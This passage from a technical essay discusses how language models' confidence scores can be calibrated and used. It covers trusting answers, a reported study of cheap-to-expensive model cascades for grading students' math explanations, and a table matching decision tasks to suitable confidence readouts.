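Someone who wants to know how far to trust an answer can use c, provided it is calibrated separately for "yes" and "no" answers, as Gupta and Ramdas propose.

Even then, the number is only a starting point for someone who has information the model lacks. Jessica Hullman, in a 2024 blog post on calibration and decision-making, points out that acting on a calibrated prediction as if it were correct is the best policy only for someone who has no other information about the case. A doctor who has examined the patient usually has such information. If the model gives a large group of patients a 10% probability of disease, and 10% of them have it, the probability can still be much higher for those in whom the doctor has felt a lump.

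Answer confidence also suits a cascade, in which a small, cheap model handles every case first and passes the hard ones to a larger model. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested this for Khan Academy, an online education provider. The models read conversations in which students explained their reasoning about high-school mathematics problems, and judged whether each student had met a given criterion. Three experts had also made each of the 2,100 yes/no judgments. After each judgment, the small model answered the question "What is the probability that your scoring judgment is correct?" If the number was below a threshold, the larger model's judgment replaced the small one's.

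The table gives agreement with the experts' majority as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. AUROC measures how well the small model's confidence separated its right judgments from its wrong ones.

| Small and large model | AUROC | Passed on | Kappa, small alone | Kappa, cascade | Kappa, large alone | Saving against large alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 0.857 | 7% | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 | 76% |
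| GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 | 0.757 | 47% | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Pro | 0.678 | 13% | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 | 81% |

The cascade was clearly worse than the large model for Gemini, but for Claude and GPT the difference could be due to chance. Burleigh concludes that a cascade's performance depends mainly on how well the small model's confidence identifies its errors.

The figures support this only in part. The Claude cascade recovered about half of the gap between its small and large models, and the Gemini cascade recovered about 60%. Claude's result looks better largely because its small model was already close to the large one, and because Burleigh chose the cheapest threshold that kept kappa within 0.02 of the large model's. The clearest limit on the Gemini cascade was that Flash-Lite used only three confidence values, so even the highest threshold tested, 0.99,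 sent just 13% of the judgments to the large model. In one case, the choice of small model mattered more than the cascade. Claude Haiku alone reached a kappa of 0.783 for $1.64 per 1,000 judgments, while the GPT cascade reached 0.763 for about $3.50.

The threshold for a cascade comes from labelled cases, so c only has to rank right answers above wrong ones and doesn't have to be calibrated. But passing a case on helps only if the larger model does better on it. On the judgments that Claude Haiku passed to Opus, kappa rose from 0.21 to 0.47, so many of those cases remained hard for Opus. Kappa also weights both kinds of error equally. If a school considered undeserved credit worse than missed credit, a "yes" should require more confidence than a "no", and the cascade would need s.

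For open-ended questions, answer confidence is the only one of the two numbers that applies.

### A table of tasks

The readouts below are for a model that answers without a chain of reasoning. If the model reasons first, s is better averaged over several chains. "Corrected" means corrected using labelled cases from the population in question.

| Task | Quantity | Calibration needed | Suitable readout |
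|---|---|---|---|
| Decide with unequal costs that may change | s | Class calibration at every threshold that might apply | Corrected label-token probability, stated s or decision model |
| Decide at one fixed threshold | s | None if labelled cases set the threshold | Label-token probability |
| Refer doubtful cases, equal costs | q | Answer calibration, or a threshold set on labelled cases; class calibration for the lowest cost | Label-token probability, or stated confidence if a few thresholds are enough |
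| Refer doubtful cases, unequal costs | s, or c with the answer | Class calibration near both thresholds | Corrected label-token probability or decision model |
| Show likely positives first | s | None, only a good ranking with few ties | Label-token probability |
| Estimate the share of positives | Average of s | Average s equal to the true share in that population | Any readout of s, corrected on a random sample |
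| Combine with other evidence | s, as odds | Class calibration and a known base rate | Corrected label-token probability or decision model |
| Tell a user how far to trust an answer | c with the answer | Answer calibration, separately for "yes" and "no" | Corrected s converted to c, or stated confidence checked for each answer |
| Pass hard cases to a stronger model | c | None if labelled cases set the threshold | Stated confidence with enough distinct values, or label-token probability |
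| Answer an open-ended question | c | Answer calibration | Stated confidence, P(True) or agreement among samples |
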